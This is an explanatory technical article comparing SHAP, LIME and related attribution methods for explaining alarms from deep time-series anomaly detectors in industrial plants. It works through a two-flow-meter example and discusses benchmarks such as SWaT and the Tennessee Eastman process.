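# SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations for time-series anomaly detectors compared

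## What does a time-series anomaly detector compute, and what is there to explain?

Time-series anomaly detection finds stretches of recorded measurements that depart from a system's normal behaviour. Water works, chemical plants, power stations and data centres use it because they produce far more readings than their operators can watch. Most recent methods are deep neural networks. Alves, Pinho and Gouveia (2026), in *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning*, screened the literature from 2019 to 2024 and found 464 papers with new detection methods, of which 393 used deep learning. Such a network reduces the readings of dozens or hundreds of instruments to one number, and an alarm goes off when the number gets too high. An operator learns from the alarm that something in the plant looks wrong, but still has to work out where.

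Several general methods for explaining machine-learning models can help explain a detector's output. SHAP divides the output among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory. LIME fits a simple linear model that imitates the detector near one input. Counterfactual methods look for an altered version of the readings that the detector would classify as normal. What-if analysis is a looser practice of changing chosen readings to see how the output changes. All of these methods work on a finished detector. Those that score each input for its share in one output produce a post-hoc attribution.

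### From readings to an alarm

A multivariate time series is a table with a column for each sensor and a new row at every time step. "Sensor" here means any input variable of the detector, including the states of actuators such as pumps and valves. The detector takes in a window, which is a block of consecutive rows. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, write the detector as a function $f$ that maps a window of $w$ time steps by $d$ sensors to a single number, the anomaly score. They use windows of 50 steps, and one of their data sets has 51 sensors, so the detector computes each score for that data set from 2,550 readings.

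The alarm depends on a threshold, which researchers set by rule of thumb from fault-free data. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), which tests explanation methods on industrial control systems, uses the 99.95th percentile of the error on normal data held out from training. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) uses the 95th percentile of the training scores. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean plus three standard deviations.

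The choice of threshold percentile greatly changes the number of false alarms. Suppose a plant logs one reading a second and its normal days keep resembling the data used to set the threshold. A threshold at the 99.95th percentile then flags about 43 normal seconds a day, and one at the 95th flags about 4,300. Some of the alarms that an explanation method has to deal with are therefore not caused by any fault.

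### Reconstruction and forecasting

Two designs dominate. Alves and colleagues sorted 409 deep detectors and found reconstruction the most common, followed by prediction.

The standard reconstruction model is the autoencoder. It squeezes the window through a narrow middle layer, which holds far fewer numbers than the window does, and then rebuilds the full window from those few numbers. The middle layer has no room for every reading separately, so training pushes the network to exploit regularities. If two tank levels always move together, one number can stand for both. A window that breaks the regularities comes back wrong, and the anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the readings $x$ and their reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

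$$s = \frac{1}{wd}\sum_{\tau=1}^{w}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(x_{\tau,j}-\hat{x}_{\tau,j}\right)^2$$

A forecasting model predicts the next reading of every sensor from the last $w$ time steps. Fung and colleagues built three, each with two layers, 64 units and a 50-step history. The convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the time axis to pick up patterns. The gated-recurrent-unit network (GRU) and the long-short-term-memory network (LSTM) process the steps in order and carry a memory forward. For all three, the anomaly score at a time step is the squared forecast error at that step, averaged over the sensors.

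Both designs usually train only on normal data. One reason is that faults are rare, and a network that classified them would need many labelled examples. The other is that a large error signals a fault only if the network does badly on faults, and the surest way to ensure this is never to train it on them.

The score measures how unfamiliar the data are, and data can be unfamiliar even when nothing has failed. Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues (2019), in *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs*, warn that a plant running at an operating point missing from the training data can set off the alarm even when every sensor is working properly.

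Detectors also fail in the opposite way, by missing real faults. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, argue that a sufficiently flexible network may reconstruct or forecast a fault as accurately as normal data, so the error stays small and no alarm goes off. On data from the test plant SWaT, described below, they found that the reconstruction model TimesNet reached an AUROC of only 22%. (AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous window scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%.) No explanation method can repair a detector this poor, but the design itself can work, since Mishra and colleagues got 96% from a plain autoencoder on the same plant under a different protocol.

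### The errors behind the score

The formula averages a separate squared error for each sensor, $s_j = (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$. Sorting the sensors by $s_j$, which is called raw-error ranking, gives a list of places to look with almost no extra computation. An autoencoder gives a finer breakdown, because every sensor has an error at every time step of the window.

Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) call forecasting and reconstruction detectors inherently explainable in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, a benchmark of failures in a cloud-storage system. Industrial work has relied on splitting the error by signal for years. In *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022), the total error raises the alarm, the individual errors identify the affected signals, and a look-up table maps those signals to a subsystem. The last step requires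 knowledge of the plant that the detector does not contain.

Some sensors are hard to predict even when the system is healthy. *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) therefore divides each sensor's absolute error by the 99.9th percentile of its errors on healthy data, so that a sensor does not rank highest just because it is noisy.

Any explanation method that needs many extra runs of the detector has to do better than ranking sensors by raw error, which needs no extra runs. That ranking leaves room for improvement, since in tests by Fung and colleagues it put the manipulated sensor first in fewer than 40% of detected attacks.

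Raw errors are also measured on the network's outputs, while SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can work on its inputs. For a forecaster, $s_j$ is the distance between the newest reading of sensor $j$ and its forecast. That forecast may depend on thousands of earlier readings from all the sensors, and ranking the sensors by $s_j$ doesn't show which of those readings made it inaccurate.

### Two flow meters on one pipe

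A toy detector with two sensors is small enough to work through by hand with every method. Two flow meters sit on the same pipe. Their standardised readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a mean of 0 in normal operation, and they normally agree because the same water passes through both. The window is one time step long, the score is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, and the threshold is 1.

Now meter 2 sticks at 1 while the true flow is 3, a high but normal value. The reading is (3, 1), the score is 4, and the alarm goes off.

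Neither reading is strange by itself. Ammar Khodja and colleagues include in their comparison a simple rule that flags any sensor more than three standard deviations from its mean. If the readings here are in units of standard deviations, that rule flags neither of them. Alves and colleagues call it an inter-metric anomaly when the relationship between sensors changes while each one looks normal alone. Detecting such anomalies is a major reason to feed all the sensors' readings to one network.

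For the raw errors, each meter needs a prediction, and the obvious one is the reading of the other meter.

| | Reading | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 (healthy) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meter 2 (stuck) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Both meters have an error of 4, so the anomaly score, which is their average, is also 4, and ranking the meters by error gives a tie. Dividing each error by that meter's usual error doesn't break the tie if the meters are equally noisy. Ranking by distance from the mean would wrongly put the healthy meter first, because its reading of 3 is further from the mean of 0 than the stuck meter's reading of 1.

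The score alone cannot break the tie between $x_1$ and $x_2$, because swapping them leaves it unchanged. Breaking the tie requires something from outside the score, such as a third meter, a maintenance log, or an assumption about replacement values, which are the readings that a method substitutes for a sensor's real ones.

### What raised the score and what broke

Whether the tie counts as a failure depends on what the operator wants to know. If the operator wants to know which readings made the score high, "both, equally" is a good answer, because the score measures the mismatch between them. But the tie doesn't help an operator decide which meter to replace, which in this case is meter 2.

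For the question about the score, the standard is faithfulness, which measures how well an explanation reflects what the detector computes, whatever the true fault is. For the question about the plant, it is root-cause accuracy, which measures how often an explanation ranks the faulty sensor near the top. An explanation can do perfectly by one standard and fail by the other, so a paper that reports only one result doesn't establish the other.

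Mishra and colleagues call the usual confusion the "symptom-as-cause" trap and list SHAP among the methods that often produce it. The root-cause standard can be strict. In the benchmark by Stanzione and colleagues, a server failure in a storage cluster disturbs metrics across the whole system, but the labels mark only the metrics of the component that the experimenters targeted. A large error on one of the other disturbed metrics correctly indicates an abnormal reading but still counts as a mistake.

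### Plants that researchers can break

To measure root-cause accuracy, researchers need faults whose cause they know, so they mostly turn to plants that they can sabotage.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), treats about 19 litres a minute in six stages. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, 2017) logged its 51 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days, seven of them normal and four with staged attacks. They count 36 attacks, SUTD's SWaT web page lists 41, and Fung and colleagues evaluate on 32, so two papers reporting results "on SWaT" may not cover the same attacks.

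WADI (Water Distribution) is a larger test bed at the same university. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 123 sensors and actuators, 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks over two days.

The Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993, simulates a chemical plant with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) lists 41 measured variables and 11 manipulated ones, and the usual data sets include about 20 scripted faults. Researchers can also use the simulation to create faults of their own. Fung and colleagues changed one variable at a time by two to five standard deviations and obtained 89 usable cases.

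### How one fault reaches healthy sensors

A fault in a real plant rarely stays where it started, and one way it spreads is through the plant itself. During one SWaT attack, Goh and colleagues faked the level reading of a feed tank (sensor LIT-301) at 1,100 mm for about seven minutes. The controller responded to the apparent surplus by running the pump to the next stage, and the real level fell below its low mark. By then the pump's behavior was unusual, but its recorded state was accurate, and only the LIT-301 reading was false.

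Late alarms make this worse. In another SWaT attack, traced by Fung and colleagues, the attacker manipulated AIT504, a conductivity analyser in the reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's prediction error was too small to trigger their GRU detector. The false value caused a shutdown sequence, other sensors drifted from their expected values, and the detector raised an alarm more than 100 seconds after the attack began. The 50-step window used for that alarm started well after the attack did, so it contained the attack's effects but not its onset.

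Fault 4 of the Tennessee Eastman process is a milder case. The inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water changes, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues found by far the largest error on the cooling-water flow. They present this as a success, and it does lead to the right part of the plant. But the error probably arose because the control loop adjusted the flow to hold the reactor's temperature, so a technician who inspected the flow valve would find it working as designed.

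Faults also spread inside the network, even when they have no physical effect on other sensors. The prediction for one sensor depends on the readings of the others, so a bad reading distorts the predictions for healthy sensors. Haldimann and colleagues call this the smearing-out effect. In the flow meter example, meter 1 correctly reads 3, and its whole error of 4 comes from a prediction based on the stuck meter. *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2026) demonstrates the same effect in a small attention network with two simulated series. An anomaly planted in one series between steps 200 and 300 passes through the network's internal representation into the reconstruction of the other.

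Principal component analysis, a linear technique much older than deep learning, also has this problem. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) cites a proof that even when exactly one sensor is faulty, the traditional contribution index need not be largest for that sensor.

Haldimann and colleagues counter the smearing by adding a term in training that disentangles the sensors. This approach has a limit, because a detector that predicted each flow meter without reference to the other would have no smearing but also could not flag a reading of 3 on one meter when the other reads 1.

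## How does SHAP divide an anomaly score among the sensors?

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) can break the tie between the two flow meters because it uses replacement values that are not part of the score. It builds on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined several earlier uses of the rule in machine learning into one method. For an anomaly detector, the sensors are the players and the anomaly score is the winnings.

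### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$. For every subset $S$ of the players, which is called a coalition, $v(S)$ is the amount that those players would earn without the others. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all coalitions $S$ that leave out player $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of players in the coalition. The term in square brackets is the amount that $i$ adds by joining $S$. If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are inside when $i$ arrives. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ joins, over all possible orders. With three players, the probability that the room is empty when $i$ arrives is 1/3, the probability that only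 one particular other player is there is 1/6, and the probability that both others are there is 1/3.

Only this formula satisfies all four of the axioms that *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) states for industrial anomaly detection.

Efficiency means that the players' values add up to $v(N)$, the amount they earn together. SHAP first subtracts a base value, which is the detector's score when every reading is replaced. If the base value is 0.2 and the alarm's score is 4, SHAP divides the remaining 3.8 among the sensors. It assigns the full amount to them even when the alarm is false.

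Symmetry means that two players get equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Two thermometers with the same reading, the same replacement value and interchangeable roles in the network therefore always get equal values.

The null-player axiom gives zero to a player who never changes a coalition's value. SHAP treats each sensor as a player, so a sensor whose readings never affect the anomaly score gets zero for every alarm, even if it is the broken one.

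By additivity, a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in the separate games. The total squared error is the sum of the squared errors for each sensor, so a sensor's SHAP value for the total is the sum of its SHAP values for those individual squared errors, provided that the replacement values are the same throughout.

### Turning a detector into a game

In the formula, $v(S)$ must be the score that the detector would give if it had only the sensors in $S$, but a trained network cannot run with some of its inputs missing. One of the older methods that Lundberg and Lee describe trains a separate model for every subset of the inputs. This is infeasible for SWaT, whose 51 sensors have about 2.3 quadrillion subsets.

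SHAP uses the same trained detector throughout and changes only its input. The sensors in the coalition $S$ keep their real readings, the others get replacement values, and the resulting score is $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the readings in $S$, which requires conditional replacement. They approximate this first with marginal replacement and then, more roughly, by setting each missing input to its mean.

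The players can also be individual readings in the window. Many studies compute a SHAP value for each reading and then add up the values for each sensor. Franco de la Peña and colleagues instead group the readings by sensor before the calculation, so that all of a sensor's readings are included or left out together.

### The flow meters under SHAP

In the example, meter 1 correctly reads 3 and meter 2 is stuck at 1. The score is $(x_1-x_2)^2$, and the replacement value for both meters is their mean, 0. The two meters form only four coalitions.

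| Meters that keep their reading | Input to the detector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Meter 1 | (3, 0) | 9 |
| Meter 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (3, 1) | 4 |

If meter 1 joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 9, and meter 2 then lowers it to 4. If meter 2 joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and meter 1 then raises it to 4. Each order has a probability of one half, so

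$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(9-0)+\tfrac12(4-1)=6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(4-9)=-2$$

The values add up to the score of 4, as efficiency requires, but the healthy meter's value is positive and the stuck meter's is negative. For any pair of readings, $\phi_1=x_1(x_1-x_2)$ and $\phi_2=x_2(x_2-x_1)$, so the meter further from 0 always gets the larger value. If meter 2 had stuck at 3 while the true flow was 1, SHAP would have ranked the stuck meter first. SHAP ranks the faulty meter first here when the fault moves its reading away from the mean, but not when the fault holds it there.

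SHAP's attribution is even more misleading when meter 2 is stuck exactly at its mean of 0. If the meters read 3 and 0, the score is 9. Replacing meter 2's reading with its mean doesn't change the score, so meter 2 is a null player and gets 0, and the healthy meter gets all 9.

SHAP has correctly divided the difference in anomaly score between the alarm and a window in which both meters read 0. But an operator knows that a flow of 3 is normal, and would rather compare the alarm with a window in which both meters read 3.

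When sensors are correlated, a healthy sensor can receive a high Shapley value even if the calculation uses no replacement values. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) defined $v(S)$ as the negative logarithm of the probability density of the readings in $S$ under normal operation, so it is high when those readings are unlikely together. They simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8, added a constant to sensor 2 only, and flagged a sensor whenever its Shapley value passed a threshold. As the constant grew, the probability of flagging the healthy sensor 1 approached one. This happens because the constant makes the two readings unlikely together, and the Shapley formula assigns part of that mismatch to each sensor.

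This result is less damaging for a ranking than for a threshold. For a large fault at a correlation of 0.8, their formula gives the faulty sensor a little over twice the value of the healthy one, so the faulty sensor would still rank first. Blum and colleagues found that testing only $v(\{i\})$, the improbability of one sensor's reading by itself, avoids the growing false alarms. They also proved that this simpler test makes the same decisions as the Shapley test when the sensors are independent. But the simpler test would fail on the flow meters, where the healthy reading of 3 is less probable than the stuck reading of 1.

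### Kernel SHAP, step by step

Calculating exact Shapley values for two sensors takes four runs of the detector. Each additional sensor doubles the number of runs, so practical methods estimate the values from a sample of coalitions. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any detector because it uses only the detector's inputs and outputs.

SHAP first draws coalitions of sensors and writes each one as a row $z'$, with a one for every sensor that keeps its real readings and a zero for every other sensor. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, follow a common recommendation and draw $2M+2{,}048$ coalitions for $M$ inputs, which would be 2,150 for 51 sensors.

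Second, it builds the altered window for each coalition and runs the detector on it. If the replacement values come from a background set of several normal windows, it runs the detector once with each and averages the outputs.

Third, it fits a linear model to the results,

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the base value and the coefficients $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$ are the estimated SHAP values. The fit minimises the squared differences between $g(z')$ and the detector's output, and each coalition has the weight

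$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of ones in the row, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{M}{|z'|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. With 51 sensors, a coalition of 1 or 50 sensors has a weight of about 0.02, while a coalition of 25 has a weight of about $3\times10^{-16}$. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they show most directly what one sensor adds by itself or what is lost when only that sensor is missing.

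The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the program makes the linear model match the detector exactly for those two coalitions, so the values always add up to the score minus the base.

The flow meters show the regression at work. The empty coalition fixes $\phi_0=0$, and the full one requires $\phi_1+\phi_2=4$. The other two coalitions have scores of 9 and 1 and equal weights of ½, so the fit has to minimise

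$$\tfrac12(9-\phi_1)^2+\tfrac12(1-\phi_2)^2$$

The minimum is at $\phi_1=6$ and $\phi_2=-2$, the same values as before. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression returns the Shapley values if it includes every coalition. With only a sample of coalitions, it returns estimates, which can change from one run to the next.

The fitted model approximates the detector poorly, though. It predicts 6 for meter 1 alone, where the detector gives 9, and −2 for meter 2 alone, where the detector gives 1. A squared difference contains an interaction between the two meters that no linear model can reproduce, and the Shapley formula splits that interaction equally between them.

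### Explaining the total error

SHAP explains a single number, but a reconstruction or forecasting network produces many, so the obvious choice is to explain the anomaly score, as in the calculation above. For an autoencoder, this means adding a final step to the network that computes the errors and sums them.

Roshan and Zafar (2021), in *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model*, used this approach to detect attacks on computer networks. They argue that raw errors can mislead because of the smearing-out effect, and that Shapley values give the true contribution of each feature. They then built a new detector from the 30 features with the highest Shapley values, and it outperformed one that used all the features. This result supports using Shapley values to choose inputs, but it doesn't show that they identify causes. In the flow meter example, SHAP on the total error ranks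 the healthy meter first, which is worse than the tie given by the raw errors.

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, applied Kernel SHAP to the total reconstruction error and found that the features with the highest SHAP values were in most cases those with the highest individual reconstruction errors. They took this as a reason for confidence in SHAP, but it is equally a reason to doubt that running SHAP on the total error is worth the extra computation.

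A sensor's SHAP value for the total score also doesn't show which errors the sensor affected. A high value may mean that the sensor's own reading was badly reconstructed, or that it worsened the reconstruction of many others. Because SHAP values are additive, explaining each sensor's squared error separately recovers this information.

### Explaining the worst-reconstructed sensors

Antwarg and colleagues preferred to explain predictions. Their algorithm starts from the raw errors and uses SHAP to find out what lies behind the largest ones:

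1. Sort the features by reconstruction error, and keep the top ones that together make up a chosen share of the total. The authors settled on 80% by trial and error.
2. For each of these features, run Kernel SHAP on its reconstructed value, with 200 records as the background set. This gives a value to every other feature for its share in the reconstruction.
3. Compare the real value with the reconstructed one. Features that pushed the reconstruction away from the real value are "contributing" to the anomaly, and those that pushed it towards the real value are "offsetting" it.
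4. Show the strongest features of both kinds in a table, in red and blue, next to the feature whose error they explain.

The third step is needed because the sign of a SHAP value shows only whether an input raised or lowered the reconstructed value. Negative SHAP values contribute to the anomaly when the real value is above the reconstructed one, and positive SHAP values contribute when it is below.

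Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The actual amount is 1 on a scaled axis, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient is 30, has no other illnesses and had a prescription five days earlier, all of which pushed the reconstruction down and so contributed to the anomaly. The patient had also been in a car accident, which pushed the reconstruction up. A ranking of raw errors would show an investigator only that the amount was unusual. The SHAP values also show why the autoencoder reconstructed a small amount, and they draw attention to the accident as a possible innocent explanation for the large one.

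The method was tested on 15,000 warranty claims at a car manufacturer, each with 1,000 features. Experts there reviewed the 114 most anomalous claims, and in over 85% of them the first one to three explanatory features explained the anomaly. Four of the experts said in interviews that the explanations clearly indicated how to examine a claim.

A second test used artificial records in which one feature is the sum of two others, $x_5=x_1+x_2$. One of the sums was altered at random in 5,000 records, and the method had to return the right set of features. It missed one feature in seven cases, and using a larger background set corrected all seven. The right set for an altered $x_5$ was all three features in the equation, so the test shows that SHAP finds the broken relationship but not whether it can tell which of the three readings broke it.

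In a third test, on 400 anomalies in a credit-card data set, they replaced the features that SHAP identified with their mean values. The average anomaly score fell from 0.0252 to 0.0173. Replacing randomly chosen features lowered it to 0.0181, so SHAP's advantage was small.

For the flow meters, the algorithm has two errors of 4 to explain. Each meter's predicted value is the other meter's reading, and the replacement value is again 0.

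| Output explained | Its value | Meter 1 (healthy) | Meter 2 (stuck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Prediction for meter 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction for meter 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Meter 1 is healthy and reads 3, while meter 2 is stuck at 1. When the model predicts meter 1, the stuck meter's value of 1 raises the prediction from 0 towards the actual reading of 3, so it counts as offsetting the anomaly. When the model predicts meter 2, the healthy meter's value of 3 raises the prediction past the actual reading of 1, so it counts as contributing to the anomaly. These labels are as misleading as the values of 6 and −2 for the total score.

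### What explaining a prediction leaves out

*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls Shapley values and LIME "deviation-agnostic" because they explain a model's prediction without accounting for how far it is from the observed value. The paper's main example is a model that predicts a building's energy use from measurements such as temperature and humidity. If the building uses far more energy than predicted, the Shapley values show how temperature and humidity led to the prediction, and they would be the same if the prediction had been correct.

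The flow meters have the same problem. Meter 2 gets a SHAP value of 1 for the prediction of meter 1 whether meter 1 reads 3, 50 or 1, even though a reading of 1 is not an anomaly. Antwarg and colleagues use the observed value to choose which features to explain and to sort the signs, but not to calculate the SHAP values. SHAP values for the total squared error depend on the observed values because the score includes them.

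If a sensor jumps to a false value and a forecasting detector raises the alarm at once, the false value is not among the inputs to the forecast. SHAP can then divide the forecast only among earlier, normal readings, and it assigns no value to the reading that set off the alarm.

The choice of output also affects comparisons between methods. Fung and colleagues used the public SHAP and LIME libraries, which take a model with a single output, so they applied both to the prediction for the sensor with the largest error. They explained the total error when they used counterfactuals and saliency maps, which are based on the network's gradients. Some of the differences they measured may therefore come from the choice of output rather than the methods.

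### Replacing sensors with whatever looks most normal

Takeishi and Kawahara keep the total score as the output and change the game. Their objection to ordinary SHAP is that it ignores what an anomaly score is for. To find out how anomalous the readings in $S$ are by themselves, they argue, the other readings should be as harmless as possible. They therefore define

$$v(S)=\min_{y}\;e(y)\quad\text{with } y_S=x_S \text{ and } y \text{ close to } x$$

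where $e$ is the anomaly score, $x$ is the real input and $y$ is an altered one. The sensors in the coalition keep their readings, and an optimiser moves all the others, within a neighbourhood of the real input, until the score is as low as it can get. No fixed replacement value is needed.

For the flow meters, suppose the neighbourhood is wide enough for one meter to move to the other's reading. If only meter 1 keeps its reading of 3, the optimiser sets meter 2 to 3 and the score is 0. If only meter 2 keeps its reading of 1, the optimiser sets meter 1 to 1 and the score is again 0. It is 0 for the empty coalition too, and 4 when both meters keep their readings. Each meter therefore gets

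$$\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(4-0)=2$$

The two meters tie, as they do with the raw errors. The healthy meter is no longer blamed for a high but normal flow. Negative values also disappear, at least under the exact definition, because fixing one more reading leaves the optimiser fewer readings to adjust and so can never lower the minimum. The method still gives no reason to prefer one meter to the other. Takeishi and Kawahara say that localising an anomaly rigorously requires a physical or causal model of the system.

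The exact version is slow because it needs an optimisation for every coalition. A faster approximation runs one optimisation for the empty coalition and one for each single feature, then averages the solutions to get replacement values for larger coalitions. It also replaces the hard limit on distance with a penalty for moving far from the real readings. After that, the calculation continues as in Kernel SHAP.

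They tested the method on six data sets of separate records, not time series, with 6 to 274 features and four kinds of detector. In each normal record they disturbed one feature and checked how high it ranked. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the disturbed feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Over the 24 combinations of data set and detector, the median was 0.76 for their method and 0.36 for Kernel SHAP with eight typical normal records as the background. When Kernel SHAP instead used the eight normal records most similar to the anomaly, its median rose to 0.72. Most of the gain over ordinary SHAP thus came from using replacement values that suit the record being explained.

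One of the four detectors was an autoencoder that used its reconstruction error as the anomaly score. For this detector, the new method beat the raw-error ranking on two data sets, tied on two and lost narrowly on two. Kernel SHAP with typical records did worse than raw errors on all six. The new method's clearer advantage over raw errors is that it also works for detectors whose score doesn't split into one error per sensor.

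*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) had earlier reported more favourable results for a simpler detector. It used probabilistic principal component analysis, which gives an exact formula for the conditional distribution of the missing features. In its numerical examples, Shapley values explained anomalies better than raw reconstruction errors did. Takeishi and Kawahara later cautioned that a distribution learned from normal data may be unreliable for the abnormal readings that need explaining.

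### How to read a SHAP value

When the output is the anomaly score, a positive SHAP value means the sensor's real readings raised the score compared with its replacement values, on average over the coalitions, and a negative value means they lowered it. The stuck meter's value is −2 because its reading of 1 is closer to the other meter's 3 than a reading of 0 would be, so the negative value is not evidence that the meter works.

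A SHAP value has the units of the output and can be negative or larger than the whole score, so it is not the probability that a sensor is faulty. Turning the values into percentages doesn't help, since the flow meters would then be 150% and −50% responsible.

The SHAP values also don't show how to change the readings to bring the score down. Meter 1, the healthy meter, has a SHAP value of 6, but setting its reading to 0 lowers the score by only 3, from 4 to 1. A drop of 6 is impossible because the score cannot go below 0. Setting meter 2 to 0 raises the score to 9. The score would fall to 0 if meter 1 read 1 or meter 2 read 3, but neither reading can be found from the 6 and the −2 alone.

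## How does LIME approximate the detector around one alarm?

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) can show how the anomaly score responds to small changes in the readings, which SHAP values do not. It fits a surrogate model, usually linear, that imitates the detector only for inputs close to the window that triggered the alarm. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method with examples from text and image classification. Like Kernel SHAP, LIME works with any detector.

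### The objective

LIME searches a family $G$ of simple models for the one that minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $x$ is the window and $g$ is a candidate surrogate. The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on a set of altered windows $z$, with more weight on those close to $x$:

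$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The surrogate's input $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, such as a row of ones and zeros in which a one marks each part that kept its real readings. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance $D$ grows. An altered window at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at $3\sigma$ has a weight of about 0.0001.

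The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complex surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, where the user chooses $K$. With $K=5$, an operator would see five sensors instead of 51.

### From a window to a list of coefficients

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Make $N$ altered copies of the window.
2. Run the detector on each copy and record the score.
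3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the real window.
4. Fit a sparse linear model to the weighted scores. Ribeiro and colleagues first use the lasso, a regression that drives most coefficients to zero, to select $K$ inputs. They then fit those $K$ again by ordinary least squares.
5. Read off the coefficients. Their signs show which inputs push the score up or down, and their sizes give a ranking.

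Most of LIME's computing time goes to running the model on the altered copies of the input. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

### Adding noise or switching segments off

LIME can alter a window by adding a small random amount to every reading. Each coefficient is then a slope, the change in the score per unit of that reading. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, set the noise as a percentage of the series' range, so that it suits the scale of both a tank level in millimetres and an acidity reading. But the slopes are comparable only if the readings are standardised.

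A single reading among thousands may barely affect the score. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) therefore groups neighbouring time steps into segments before applying LIME or SHAP to machine-health data. LIME can then keep the real readings in some segments and replace those in others. Each coefficient estimates how much the score changes when a segment has its real readings instead of replacement values.

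The segment length determines how precisely LIME can locate a fault in time. A SWaT window of 50 steps and 51 sensors has 2,550 switches if every reading is its own segment, 255 if segments last ten steps, and 51 if each sensor is one segment. With one segment per sensor, LIME cannot show when the fault began. Short segments could show this, but the readings on either side of a missing one may give the network much the same information, which hides the effect of removing it.

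In *TS-MULE*, Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) compared six ways of choosing the segments for forecasting networks. The simplest cuts the series into equal lengths. Others cut where the readings move to a different level, or where a stretch of the series stops resembling its closest match elsewhere. To test the explanations, they set the highest-ranked readings to zero and measured the change in forecast error. They divided this by the change from altering random positions, so a ratio above 1 means the explanation did better than chance.

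Equal segments worked well on 24-step windows of air-quality data, while cuts based on changes in similarity did better on 72-step windows of traffic data. The placement of the cuts can determine whether an explanation is useful. For a recurrent network on the traffic data, the ratio was 9.29 with similarity-based cuts but 0.62, which is worse than chance, with segments of exponentially growing length.

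The values used to replace a segment matter as much. Nguyen and colleagues describe three options in LEFTIST, an earlier version of LIME for time series: random noise, a straight line between the ends of the segment, or a segment from another training series. A straight line is a poor choice for a stuck sensor, as is the segment's own mean, because both reproduce the constant reading. Replacing the segment then changes nothing, so the broken sensor gets a coefficient of zero.

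Random noise creates the opposite problem. Nguyen and colleagues object that a burst of noise in a record of a country's electricity consumption has no real meaning. Such a burst can itself register as an anomaly and raise the detector's score, which makes the real readings seem to have kept the score down.

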